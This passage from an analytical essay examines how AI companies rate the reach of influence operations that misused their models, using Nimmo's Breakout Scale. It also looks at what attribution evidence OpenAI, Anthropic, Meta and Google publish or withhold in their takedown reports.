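- The most popular video had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87.

OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. Without a breakout to other communities, Category 2 is the right rating, even though a quarter of a million views would be respectable for a small news channel. The total may also include repeat and automated views.

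The correction from Category 3, which followed findings by VIGINUM and others that the British partnerships were fictional, is less straightforward. A real partnership would have been evidence that the sites' editors had accepted the material. But the operators still placed articles on those sites, and a reader who found one would have been just as exposed to it as if an editor had approved it. The lower rating is justified only if few people found the articles. That is plausible, because a page added through a technical flaw may have no link from the home page, but the sites' visitor records would show whether it is true.

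### The Bangladeshi case and the threshold for Category 3

Category 3 is harder to judge because investigators must decide whether a channel carrying the content belongs to the operation, a sympathiser or a separate community. Anthropic's GTG-54006 case, the fake news operation run by one person in Bangladesh, shows why this matters.

The operator wanted to reach rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. The stories had to be simple "so even village people understand", and they accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style government. The operator planned to turn the stories into a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and wrote a second program that queued YouTube videos up to a month ahead. In internal messages, the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

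Anthropic reports at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. 100 runs of the operator's program would produce exactly these totals, since each run requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The totals measure what the operator made, but not how much of it became video or how many people watched.

Anthropic rated the operation Category 3 because videos that matched its output appeared on several channels and accounts across the three platforms. It found no evidence that the content had reached an audience beyond those accounts. Together, these findings point to Category 2 under Nimmo's definition. The higher rating would be correct if some of the channels belonged to other people with audiences of their own, but Anthropic does not establish this. In the same collection, it rated the Malaysian platform Category 2 because its content was on several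 platforms without evidence of a breakout into authentic communities. The two findings are almost the same, so the different ratings don't show that the Bangladeshi operation reached more people.

The three Iranian institutions in GTG-34001 also received a shared Category 3 rating, although Anthropic describes them as separate operations. Anthropic had seen channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guard distribute the content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service, and elsewhere. If those channels' subscribers all support the Guard, they may be a single community in Nimmo's sense, however many channels they use.

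The International Burke Institute is a better fit. Brandt reports that OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 3, with some signs of breaking out to authentic audiences, though most of its posts had few views. The institute replied to real writers' Substack posts, which exposed their readers to its name, even if few of them followed the link.

### Bogus Bylines and the value of a media outlet

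In October 2026 OpenAI reported an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", that used at least seven invented journalists to pitch editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches and draft internal reports. They wrote their prompts mainly in Persian, connected through VPNs and appeared to be in Iran. OpenAI thought the activity resembled a commercial firm's work for a client, but identified neither the firm nor the client.

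OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 articles under the false names between July 2025 and October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. There may have been fewer original articles, since several sites can syndicate the same one. The outlets were small or medium-sized and mostly covered international affairs and the Middle East, though one had nearly two million Facebook followers.

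Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which got relatively few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI's Category 4 rating nevertheless matches the definition fairly well. Editors published the operators' articles as ordinary journalism, which gave the operation access to each outlet's readers and some of its credibility. Nimmo does not say how large an outlet must be to count as mainstream, so a stricter analyst might exclude the smallest ones. The two million followers are an upper limit on one outlet's usual Facebook audience and a poor guide to how many people read any particular article. The small number of comments does not prove that few people read the articles, because most readers of foreign policy articles never comment. The outlets' own traffic figures would be far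 more informative.

Bogus Bylines is two categories above Stop News because outside editors accepted its work, although nobody has shown that more people saw it.

Anthropic also rated the Central African case Category 4. The material aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo, which All Eyes on Wagner found the Wagner Group had created and funded in 2017, so airing it there did not involve persuading independent editors. The rating is still defensible because other local outlets carried the material too. The operators also got airtime from the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Ownership may hardly matter to the audience. Anthropic found that the widest authentic reach in its nine cases came through state media, including FM and shortwave radio, which already have listeners before an operation begins.

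Anthropic did not give a category to GTG-24015, the Russian state media case. It described results ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text broadcast on television. The scale fits such cases awkwardly because their content starts in the media and does not need to break out of social networks.

### Why Dark Clark received a 5

OpenAI identified Dark Clark largely from the operators' own reports and gave it a rating of 5. Johnson describes this rating and the 4 given to the Iranian operation as the first high-impact ratings OpenAI has published, and connects them with fact-checks and official denials. In March 2026 the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May the Bolivian government denied the story about cutting off the water supply to La Paz.

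These responses show that the fakes had spread beyond the operators' own accounts. It is less clear that the responses meet the test for Category 5. A fact-check is media coverage, which belongs in Category 4 at most, and it challenges the claim rather than repeating it uncritically. A denial comes from a prominent person or institution and may introduce the rumour to people who had not heard it. But in Nimmo's examples of Category 5, the prominent person passes the claim on. The musician Roger Waters repeated a false story about a Syrian rescue group, and Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.

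Officials may also deny a rumour before it has spread far. Bolivia was going through anti-government protests when the recording appeared, and a false report that the capital was about to lose its water could have caused panic within hours. The government would have had good reason to respond even to a few hundred shares. The denial is therefore strong evidence that officials had noticed the recording, but weaker evidence that much of the public had.

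The story about Stepan Bandera might justify a higher rating. A member of the European Parliament reacted to the event at a Peruvian school by suggesting an entry ban, and Nimmo's essay places a similar reaction in Category 6, that of a member of a parliament who wants an organisation banned because of a false story. But the school event was real, and the only evidence linking the operators to it is their own claim. If they did not send the email, they should get no category for what followed. A rating of reach can therefore depend on an unproven claim about who caused an event.

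A single rating also hides how much a long campaign's reach can vary. Nimmo advises analysts to treat such a campaign as a series of moments, each with its own category. Spamouflage, the Chinese operation, usually stayed in Category 2. For example, one of its videos about the epidemic in the United States got shares only from a set of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures. Another video on the same subject reached Category 5 when Venezuela's foreign minister shared it with 1.7 million followers. A similar description of Dark Clark would give the usual category of its research articles and fake recordings, then list the few that went further. Without that detail, "5 out of 6" looks like a grade for the whole operation. Johnson's article calls the ratings a measure of severity, although the scale was not designed to measure that.

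### What a category leaves out

An operation can do serious harm without breaking out. In the case that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk live with his contacts inside the country. They also kept profiles of other Iranians with their arrest histories. A conversation with one person on one platform would be in Category 1, yet it could lead to that person's arrest. The Chinese user's reports about efforts to frighten dissidents raise the same problem, because the intended audience was sometimes a single critic.

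Other operators want to be trusted by a small group. In April 2025, Anthropic wrote about its influence-as-a-service case that the field needed new ways to assess operations built around relationships and community membership. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) takes up this criticism, arguing that the Breakout Scale works for operations that need to go viral. It proposes a framework that also covers how far operators have joined a community, individual conversations between people and AI, and information in the models themselves. An operation in which a fake resident spends a year in a ferry workers' group and then influences its ten most active members might never rate above Category 1 on the Breakout Scale.

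Private messages are another gap, since neither an AI company nor a public search can track them. João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos, a contributor to the 2022 collection, calculates how far a message could spread through WhatsApp groups, which then had a maximum of 256 members. If every member forwards a message to another full group, it reaches about 65,500 people after one round and 16.7 million after two. Those are upper limits, because groups overlap and most people forward very little. But he also reports that researchers found 90 WhatsApp groups containing a false claim that Brazil's electoral court was nullifying votes. Each recipient of a forwarded file has a separate copy, so the file can return to public platforms after they delete the original post. An investigator who sees only the public posts may rate such a campaign's reach too low.

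Fake engagement causes the opposite error. The Malaysian platform let its user choose how many artificial views each target should receive. An analyst who took those view counts at face value would think the campaign had found a large audience. Nimmo's approach gives some protection, because a thousand fake accounts that share one another's posts don't count as a new community, but it works only if the analyst can recognise the accounts as fake.

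Paid promotion is harder to classify. The Mashhad operation paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels, according to Anthropic, and some of the people who saw it there were presumably real. Their exposure counts under Nimmo's test, but it shows only that the operators had a budget, not that anybody wanted to share the message.

### Whether exposure changes minds

Researchers need different evidence to find out whether an operation changed anyone's opinion. They have to know who saw the content and compare those people's views with those of similar people who did not.

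For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the election campaign and linked their answers to the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents had on average about four posts a day from the Russian accounts in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

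The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is good evidence against a large effect from those tweets, but it does not rule out a small one. The study did not cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. Exposure was also not random, so the finding depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between the users.

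Experiments that have people read propaganda do find that it persuades some of them. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested articles on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of participants agreed with an article's main claim without reading it, compared with 47% of those who read original propaganda from covert campaigns and 44% of those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Participants answered soon after reading, so the study provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

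A 2025 study by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, *Generative propaganda*, examined a Russia-linked website that had begun to use AI. The site published more after it adopted AI, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The findings are compatible. Propaganda can persuade a person who reads an entire article, but an ordinary user may see only a few scattered posts among hundreds of others, often from accounts they already agree with. This supports Nimmo's decision to start with exposure. It also means that a high category does not show that an operation persuaded anyone. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats persuasion as an unresolved question for campaigns that use AI.

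### When publicity adds to the reach

A takedown report can bring an operation more attention than its operators did. Most of the Burke Institute's posts had few views, but after OpenAI's report, newspapers and think tanks in several countries wrote about the institute. Many more people have now heard of its sovereignty index, and most of them learned at the same time that the institute's library contained copied articles. Such coverage should not raise the operation's category, because the 2022 definition requires uncritical reporting.

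The risk is greater when a journalist repeats the false claim in a headline and explains its origin further down. Nimmo therefore suggests different responses for different categories:

- **Categories 1 and 2.** Investigators may do better to keep watching until they can make a confident attribution.
- **Category 3.** They should tell the platforms first and may want to delay public disclosure, since press coverage could push the operation into Category 4.
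- **Categories 5 and 6.** The public has already met the claims, so there is a stronger case for exposing the operation immediately.

AI companies often publish cases in the lowest two categories. Publishing them is easier to defend once the company has banned the accounts and no longer expects to learn much by watching them. A public record of a failed operation can also help investigators recognise it later. They identified Secondary Infektion behind the British trade leak because earlier researchers had described its habits while it was still in Category 2. But much of that benefit comes from technical details, which a company can publish without repeating the operation's best slogans.

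Some operators try to provoke the coverage. In 2024, researchers at CheckFirst and Reset Tech described a pro-Russian campaign, which they named "Operation Overload", that emailed its own fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate. Each published fact-check took up the checkers' time and gave the fake another audience. If analysts treat a fact-check as proof that a story had already spread, such a campaign can raise its own rating by getting its fakes checked.

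A high rating may even help the operators. The people behind Dark Clark had a superior to satisfy, and a published 5 out of 6 from an American AI company would be more impressive in their next report than anything they could invent. OpenAI can reduce that risk by naming the fake the rating was based on and the person who amplified it, which would also let readers check the rating against Nimmo's test.

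## What evidence the companies publish and withhold

Readers can check the claims in a takedown report, such as its rating of reach, only if the company publishes enough evidence. Companies tend to publish the most about the content and the least about the evidence linking it to an operator, so outsiders can often confirm that an operation existed but not who ran it.

### How the reports compare

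OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published influence cases between June and September 2026, in quite different formats. Google's bulletins give much less detail.

| | OpenAI, June and August 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Meta, August 2026 | Google, as François and douek described it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains and handles | The Burke Institute and some of its channels; X handles of commentators whom operators attacked | A sample from the 70-site network, with the full list "available separately"; indicators for most other cases | Some domains in the text, other indicators on the code-sharing site GitHub | None |
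| Sample outputs | Matched comments; an AI-edited photograph beside the original | Screenshots and archived copies of posts | Translated adverts and posts | None |
| Number of accounts | "A cluster" in August, "two clusters" in June | Given in eight of nine cases, from one to 29 | Exact counts for each network | Number of channels or other assets |
| Confidence words | "Very likely" Russian, "likely" Chinese | "High confidence" in two of nine cases | Mostly "links to", sometimes "likely" | "Linked to" a country |
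| Method of attribution | Language of prompts, use of VPNs, public sources | Ranges from shared hosting and users' own words to unexplained "clear links" | Seldom explained; occasionally a shared contractor or an earlier network | No published standard |
| Impact rating | Breakout Scale | Breakout Scale in eight of nine cases | No rating, but followers and advertising spending | None |
| Corrections | Lowered its rating of "Stop News" in October 2025 | No revision of its earlier influence case | Revised the attribution of an Iranian operation in 2025 | François and douek mention none |
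| Data given to outsiders | Information to Meta in the Burke case | Indicators to "industry and research partners" in two cases | Indicators open to anyone on GitHub | None |

The Burke Institute case shows how the formats complement each other. OpenAI described the Russian prompts and the copied articles. Meta counted seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts, with about 200 followers on each service. The operators had spent around $6,400 on advertising, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The follower counts fit OpenAI's finding that the audience was small, though adverts can also reach people who don't follow the accounts. Meta's only statement about who was responsible was that its investigation revealed links to actors in Russia. Readers can't tell whether those links came from log-ins, payments or the information OpenAI had supplied.

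Meta's exact counts can also give a false impression of scale. A network from Israel had 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts and about 248,000 Instagram followers. One from France and Spain had only 14 accounts and 24 Pages, but the Pages had about 184,200 followers. The Israeli operators ran automated accounts to boost their main ones, and Meta did not say how many of the followers were real.

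"Links to" is a common but especially vague phrase in takedown reports. *Old Meets New in Online Influence* (Goldstein, 2024) discusses a network that Meta had connected to people with links to two media organisations, Al Mayadeen and LuaLua TV. That wording could cover anyone from a junior employee to the chief executive. OpenAI expresses more degrees of certainty. Its June 2025 report describes one case as "likely" from Cambodia, another as "apparently" from the Philippines and others as "potentially linked" to Russia and Iran.

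Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind an operation with about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one. Outsiders can look up the accounts' near-identical posts of 4 June 2026, which support the claim of coordination. But the attribution to the officials rests almost entirely on material that only Anthropic has seen, including an instruction file that named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work and evidence that the user funded the network.

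Google's format gives readers even less to check. In a 2020 bulletin that François and douek quote, Google reported terminating 186 YouTube channels linked to China. Most had uploaded non-political spam, and the bulletin gave no examples. Google's bulletin for the second quarter of 2025 used much the same form for more than 7,700 channels linked to China.

Microsoft's reports are closer to intelligence briefings. They name groups and give selected examples. In August 2024 the company identified two Iranian websites aimed at American voters, Nio Thinker and Savannah Time. About a week later OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts from the same operation, STORM-2035, and credited Microsoft's findings. Even a short list of names can help another company find accounts it had missed.

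Published details also let outsiders build their own records. The unofficial *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* collects 214 operations from 71 of Meta's reports, with advertising figures for 156 of them that total more than $22.7 million. The dashboard makes Meta's claims easier to search and compare, but it repeats any mistakes in them.

Meta has kept publishing indicators, though it now reports less often. Its *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) lists them in an appendix, and its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a section on sharing them.

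### Reasons for withholding evidence

The case for withholding records to protect privacy is strongest when they contain information about victims. In the People's Mojahedin case, operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. If Anthropic published that material, the Iranian authorities could use it too. In the UAE case, the user wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic did not name them, which protects them if they didn't know where the text came from.

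François and douek think platforms disclosed so much about the Internet Research Agency partly because its accounts were fake, so they had no real person's privacy to protect. But a network can also include real people's accounts. Meta reported that the operators of one Russian operation ran Pages through a mix of fake and compromised accounts. A full list of those accounts would have included people whose accounts had been hijacked.

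Twitter dealt with this problem by releasing its data in two versions. In the public version, codes replaced identifying details, so researchers could see which posts came from the same account without learning its name. Approved researchers could ask for the original. An AI company could do the same, but prompts are harder to anonymise because users type names into them. A safer option would be to let vetted researchers read a sample in a secure room and take away only their conclusions.

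Publishing evidence can help operators avoid detection. If the AI company in the ferry port case revealed that a shared payment card had exposed the nine accounts, the next team would use a different card for each account. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to return and has built detectors for that operator's habits, so it has good reason not to describe those habits fully.

Operators also learn without reports, by trial and error, which secrecy slows but can't stop. Goldstein describes how, after Meta blocked an advert from Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign, the people behind it submitted new versions with an increasingly thick line through the text. They also tried captions and images that alternated between politics and croissants.

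Much of the evidence has no such value to operators. They already know which websites they own and which accounts they have lost, so a company gives little away by listing them. It can also describe the type of evidence without revealing the exact test. Readers learn far more from "payment records and an uploaded invoice both identify the agency" than from "links to an agency", and the company need not reveal which card it traced. It could show the test to vetted researchers and publish it once it is no longer in use.

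**Legal risk.** A person or company named in a report may be innocent, and may sue. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, which summarizes a study by Pamment and Smith that Hybrid CoE co-published, lists litigation and commercial fallout among the things to weigh before assigning blame. An AI company may also have duties to the user whose records it publishes.

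Secrecy can also be unfair to the accused. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic did not explain the "clear links" it cited, which makes it harder for BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri to show that someone misused its name. Without publishing the documents, Anthropic could have said whether the links were payments, staff accounts or domain records. A vetted researcher could also read the documents under a confidentiality agreement and report whether they support the accusation.

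When a takedown report doesn't name the client behind an operation, the company could say whether it doesn't know who the client is or knows but is withholding the name out of legal caution. Either statement would leave the client unidentified.

In March 2018 Reddit said it had disclosed little about Russian activity because it did not want to "tip our hand too much while we are investigating". This is a sound reason if the operators are still active on a service or if the police hope to seize evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI shared information about both of its October 2026 cases with the relevant authorities, which might also limit what OpenAI can say.

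This reason should weaken with time, however. Facebook's disclosures about the Internet Research Agency in September 2017 did not stop US prosecutors from bringing charges the following February. The prosecutors also praised the cooperation of several companies, including Facebook and Twitter. The case is an imperfect guide because the defendants were in Russia and the prosecutors had little chance of arresting them. But a company could at least say that it is withholding evidence for an investigation and set a date to reconsider.

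### François and douek's critique

François and douek argue that detailed takedown reports exist because of a political accident, since platforms had never disclosed as much about similar campaigns outside the United States. In early 2017, an operation from Russia used strikingly similar methods against the French presidential election. French lawmakers did not press the platforms as American lawmakers had, and the platforms published no detailed data. As a result, French researchers preparing for the 2022 election had no public examples of those methods to study.

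The companies soon stopped making some of their early disclosures. In January 2018 Twitter said that it had notified about 1.4 million people who may have engaged with the Russian accounts. Tumblr emailed affected users to tell them which fake accounts they had dealt with. By 2021, none of the major platforms routinely notified users in this way. In October 2020 Facebook also published what it called the first in a series of reports on deceptive behaviour outside its main category, but a year later it had not published a second.

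François and douek mainly object to what they call the "transparency cliff". Suppose Facebook finds the 60 fake residents who opposed the ferry port sale. If it classifies them as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the public may learn where the network came from and see examples of its posts. If it classifies them as spam, they are only counted in a total of millions. Facebook decides which label to use.

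The labels differed between companies. By August 2021, Spamouflage, the Chinese operation, had appeared in Google's bulletins and Twitter's archive but not in Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Facebook disclosed networks connected to two American political groups, Turning Point USA and associates of Roger Stone. These networks had also been active on other platforms, but neither Google nor Twitter disclosed them.

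François and douek argue that this system rewards companies for applying the category broadly when they want to look vigilant and narrowly when they want to avoid attention. Their examples show inconsistency but do not prove that any company chose a label for either reason. As they acknowledge, a campaign may break one platform's rules but not another's, or one company may have had fewer investigators available. Cases that companies leave unpublished for business or political reasons are even harder to study.

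François and douek also point out that when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose most can fare worse. Facebook and Twitter were criticized for acting too late against Turning Point USA, while Google, which had not said whether it investigated, avoided criticism. François and douek want companies either to report every operation that meets the companies' own definition or to explain why they left some out.

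AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the "most notable and novel" activity it had identified, not as typical misuse. That makes its selection criteria clear, but readers can't tell from the nine published cases whether it found ten or 1,000. Companies could publish how many influence investigations they conducted, how many they left unpublished, and the general reasons, without revealing any user's identity.

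### The case for publishing more

Pamment and Smith found that a typical takedown announcement names those responsible but rarely includes the evidence. Readers had to take most of the accusations on the companies' word. According to Hybrid CoE, Google, Facebook and Twitter had by then announced more than 350 takedowns since 2018.

The complaint applies less to the AI companies' best cases in 2026. Anyone can compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals, and other investigators can use the shared hosting identifier Anthropic reported to test its grouping of the French agency's sites. The complaint still applies to much of Meta's latest report, which describes each network's behaviour at length but covers attribution in a sentence.

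Pamment and Smith see the best prospects for collaboration in behavioural evidence, contextual evidence and the legal and ethical assessment. Their assessment is realistic, but it leaves out the technical evidence that usually gives the strongest link to an operator. Better cooperation in those three areas would help researchers understand campaigns but might not let them check who was responsible.

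Goldstein argues that Meta should expand its reports, even though they often describe the same tactics. Meta can see records that independent researchers can't collect, so its attributions are among the strongest in the field. The public learns from them which politicians and marketing firms use fake accounts, and investigators get new leads. Exposure may also deter others who value their reputation, but it is probably least effective against operators such as those behind Doppelganger, whom Meta first reported in 2022 and was still removing in 2026.

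Among other changes, Goldstein suggests that companies publish individual cases of spam and scams as well as political ones, which would reduce François and douek's transparency cliff. Meta has since moved in that direction. Its August 2026 report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan and 5,000 Instagram accounts from Uganda that posed as charities.

Companies can also give researchers data before a takedown. Meta used to do this routinely with Graphika, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Researchers can then watch live accounts reply to people and attract followers, much of which is hard to reconstruct after Meta removes the accounts. By late 2024 the practice seemed to have slowed, which Goldstein inferred from the small number of recent reports by outside groups.

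Goldstein also proposes bringing outside researchers into Meta's team for short projects and publishing the results. The researchers could examine the evidence for an attribution without Meta making it public. But Meta would choose the researchers and the projects, so the results would count as independent checks only if Meta gave up any right to block unwelcome findings.

Data from old disclosures can stay useful for years. Reddit published its list of accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency in 2018, and Schneider and colleagues used it to study troll behaviour eight years later. No AI company has released a comparable set of prompts from influence operations, so researchers can't yet do a similar study of how operators use models.

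### Who can see the data now

Twitter's archive was the fullest public source of this kind, but when François and douek finished their article in October 2021, its newest data dated from February. In 2022 Twitter turned to a consortium of approved researchers for new releases. That project stalled after Elon Musk bought the company in October. In 2023 the company, which became X that year, ended the free data access that many academics had relied on.

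On 14 August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, also covers public posts but is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

In Europe, researchers now have some legal rights to data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". It creates two kinds of access:

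- **Public data.** Qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, can ask a company for data that is already publicly accessible on its service.
- **Internal data.** Vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for data that the public can't see. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

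The rules on researchers' access to companies' internal data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act took effect on 29 October 2025. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate, or the measures against those risks. A company can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, which are common reasons for withholding evidence, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

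The right is useful only if companies comply. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act, including by obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 covers an AI company only if the Commission designates one of its services. A chatbot with a widely used search function could qualify, but a model that customers reach through their own software would be much harder to fit into the law's categories. Even for a designated chatbot, researchers would have to show that they needed access to private conversations and could protect the people in them.

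The main AI laws do not give outside researchers a right to see records of misuse. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a few hundred covert political comments would be unlikely to count as an incident under either law. A European researcher who doubts the attribution of the Burke Institute can apply for Meta's records of the institute's Pages under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but would probably see the prompts only if OpenAI chose to share them.

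## Why a company might claim too much

Readers who can't see the prompts must rely on OpenAI's judgement about who promoted the Burke Institute. Most attributions by AI companies require similar trust, and the companies often benefit from the cases they publish. Suppose the AI company in the ferry port case also hoped to sell software to the foreign bidder. Its finding that a hired agency ran the campaign against the sale could still be correct, but readers would have good reason to examine the evidence more closely.

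Critics can easily accuse a company of exaggerating, which is hard for the company to disprove. The accusation is more useful if it predicts what a report will contain.

| Motive | What it predicts in a report | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To look vigilant | Large totals of removed accounts, with little about how long they had been active or what they achieved | The company admits what it missed and credits others' tips |
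| To make its models look powerful | Emphasis on speed, autonomy and "firsts" | The company describes the model's mistakes and the dull tasks it did |
| To support a policy position | A hostile purpose that the operators' own words do not show, and political language that the findings do not need | The company stresses that the operation was small and that real people hold the same views |
| To discredit critics | No clear line between fake accounts and real opponents, and a lower standard of proof for attacks on the company | The company separates the two and concedes criticisms that are true |

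An honest company will sometimes show the same signs. If it did remove 10,000 accounts, for example, it will report a large total. The best test is therefore to compare claims within one report. If the claims that help the company have weaker evidence or firmer wording than the rest, its interests have probably influenced the text. But this test will not catch a company that picks convenient cases and describes them accurately.

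### Two campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's June 2026 report covers only two cases, both about American technology policy, in which the company has a stake. It needs data centres to train and run its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of US projects in 2025, worth more than $150 billion in potential investment.

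The users in the first cluster, "Data Center Bandwagon", generated comments and comic strips for accounts that posed as Americans. Some of these concerned a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power companies to guarantee supply for a future year. The users asked ChatGPT to argue that data centres were pushing up the auction price and that households would pay for it. They based the comic strips on a regional newspaper's reporting, and the X accounts linked to genuine news stories, so the deception was mainly about who was speaking.

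The users in the second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", generated comments and cartoons that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping.

| Claim | Evidence for "Data Center Bandwagon" | Evidence for "Tech and Tariffs" |
|---|---|---|
| The users were likely in China | Prompts in Simplified Chinese, VPNs, attacks on Chinese dissidents abroad | The same, plus requests for content that would benefit China |
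| They had ties to a contractor or the security system | An uploaded strategy document and work reports, which suggest a social media team at a private technology company with provincial government clients | Vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one user's description of his or her accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters |
| They reached few people | No evidence of "meaningful breakout" | Little or no visible engagement with most posts, and a Category 1 rating |

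OpenAI had good grounds for placing both clusters in China. Simplified Chinese alone would not be enough, since people in Singapore and Malaysia use it too. But the first cluster also requested insults aimed at "Teacher Li", a dissident whom the Chinese law enforcement user had targeted too. The second requested risk assessments of petitioning, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai. Few people outside the Chinese authorities and their contractors would need these.

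The link to a contractor is harder to judge because OpenAI neither named the technology company nor explained how it knew about the provincial clients. It may have learned about them from the work reports, which would be fairly good evidence of where the users worked. But a firm with government clients can also do other work. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to pay for attacks on dissidents, but it is less clear why a province would pay for comments about American electricity bills. The firm might have had another client, or it might have been building believable American accounts for later use. One of the users' reports recommended using current affairs to establish new Facebook accounts.

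The vocabulary in "Tech and Tariffs" is similarly weak evidence, because a private firm that sold monitoring reports to the police would use the same terms. OpenAI's wording allows for this, since it called the terms "consistent with individuals associated with China's public security system" and acknowledged that it could not identify the institution.

Both campaigns appear to have had very little reach, although OpenAI's report rates only "Tech and Tariffs". CyberScoop's *‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* gives the two campaigns ratings of 1 and 2. The 2 presumably belongs to "Data Center Bandwagon", whose content appeared on several platforms.

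OpenAI goes furthest beyond its evidence when it discusses purpose. It wrote that themes like these could encourage distrust of American institutions and companies "to help Beijing gain a strategic advantage in AI development". But it quotes no prompt or work report in which the users mention slowing down American AI. It inferred the purpose from who would benefit, which is weak evidence when the client is unknown.

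### The accounts that attacked OpenAI

From late 2025, a set of X accounts posted versions of a story that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false" and judged that the accounts were likely part of the network that posted the "Tech and Tariffs" material. This claim concerns the company more directly than any other in the report, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

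For the cartoons and comments, OpenAI could match posts on X with text and images in its own logs. It had no such match for the accounts that attacked it, because none appeared to have posted text from its models. It relied on their public behaviour instead:

- **Reposts.** The accounts repeatedly interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts and amplified them. Some reposted a ChatGPT-generated post about US intelligence agencies allegedly hacking mobile networks.
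- **A shared quote-tweet.** Accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted it, and every one appeared inauthentic.
- **Creation dates.** All the accounts that quoted the post dated from late 2025. They had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. X appears to have suspended all of them independently of OpenAI's assessment.

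The quote-tweet is the best of these clues. If only fake accounts quote a post, somebody probably directed them to it, whereas two unrelated groups might both come across a popular post.

However, that person could have been a seller of fake engagement. Such sellers create accounts in batches and use them for many customers. One customer might have paid to promote cartoons about tariffs and another to damage OpenAI. The seller could also have had the accounts repost one another to make them look active. A single seller would explain all three clues, so they are much less independent than they seem. They are good evidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated, but not that the "Tech and Tariffs" users ordered the attack on OpenAI.

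X's log-in records could help decide between these explanations, for instance by showing whether the same people wrote both sets of posts. OpenAI does not report having seen them.

OpenAI's wording is also inconsistent. When it sets out the evidence, it describes the accounts as "likely part of the same X network". But on the page that introduces the case, it describes a "PRC-origin network" that was "discrediting OpenAI", and when it discusses impact, it refers to "this operation targeting OpenAI". OpenAI also sometimes drops the word "likely" when it describes the Chinese origin of the ChatGPT users, but that does less harm because the evidence for their origin is better.

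OpenAI then offers a reason why China might have wanted to attack it. In 2022, the Chinese network Spamouflage used fake accounts to denigrate Lynas, a rare earths company that planned a processing plant in Texas, and later two other companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant judged that the network aimed to harm companies that challenged China's dominance of the industry. OpenAI argues that the Communist Party had recently made AI a similar priority in its recommendations for the next five-year plan, and that Trump had just announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

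The comparison shows that Chinese operators have attacked foreign companies before. It adds little evidence that they did so here, because tariffs and AI were prominent subjects throughout late 2025 and almost any campaign from those months would have fitted the timing.

### OpenAI's interests and its restraint

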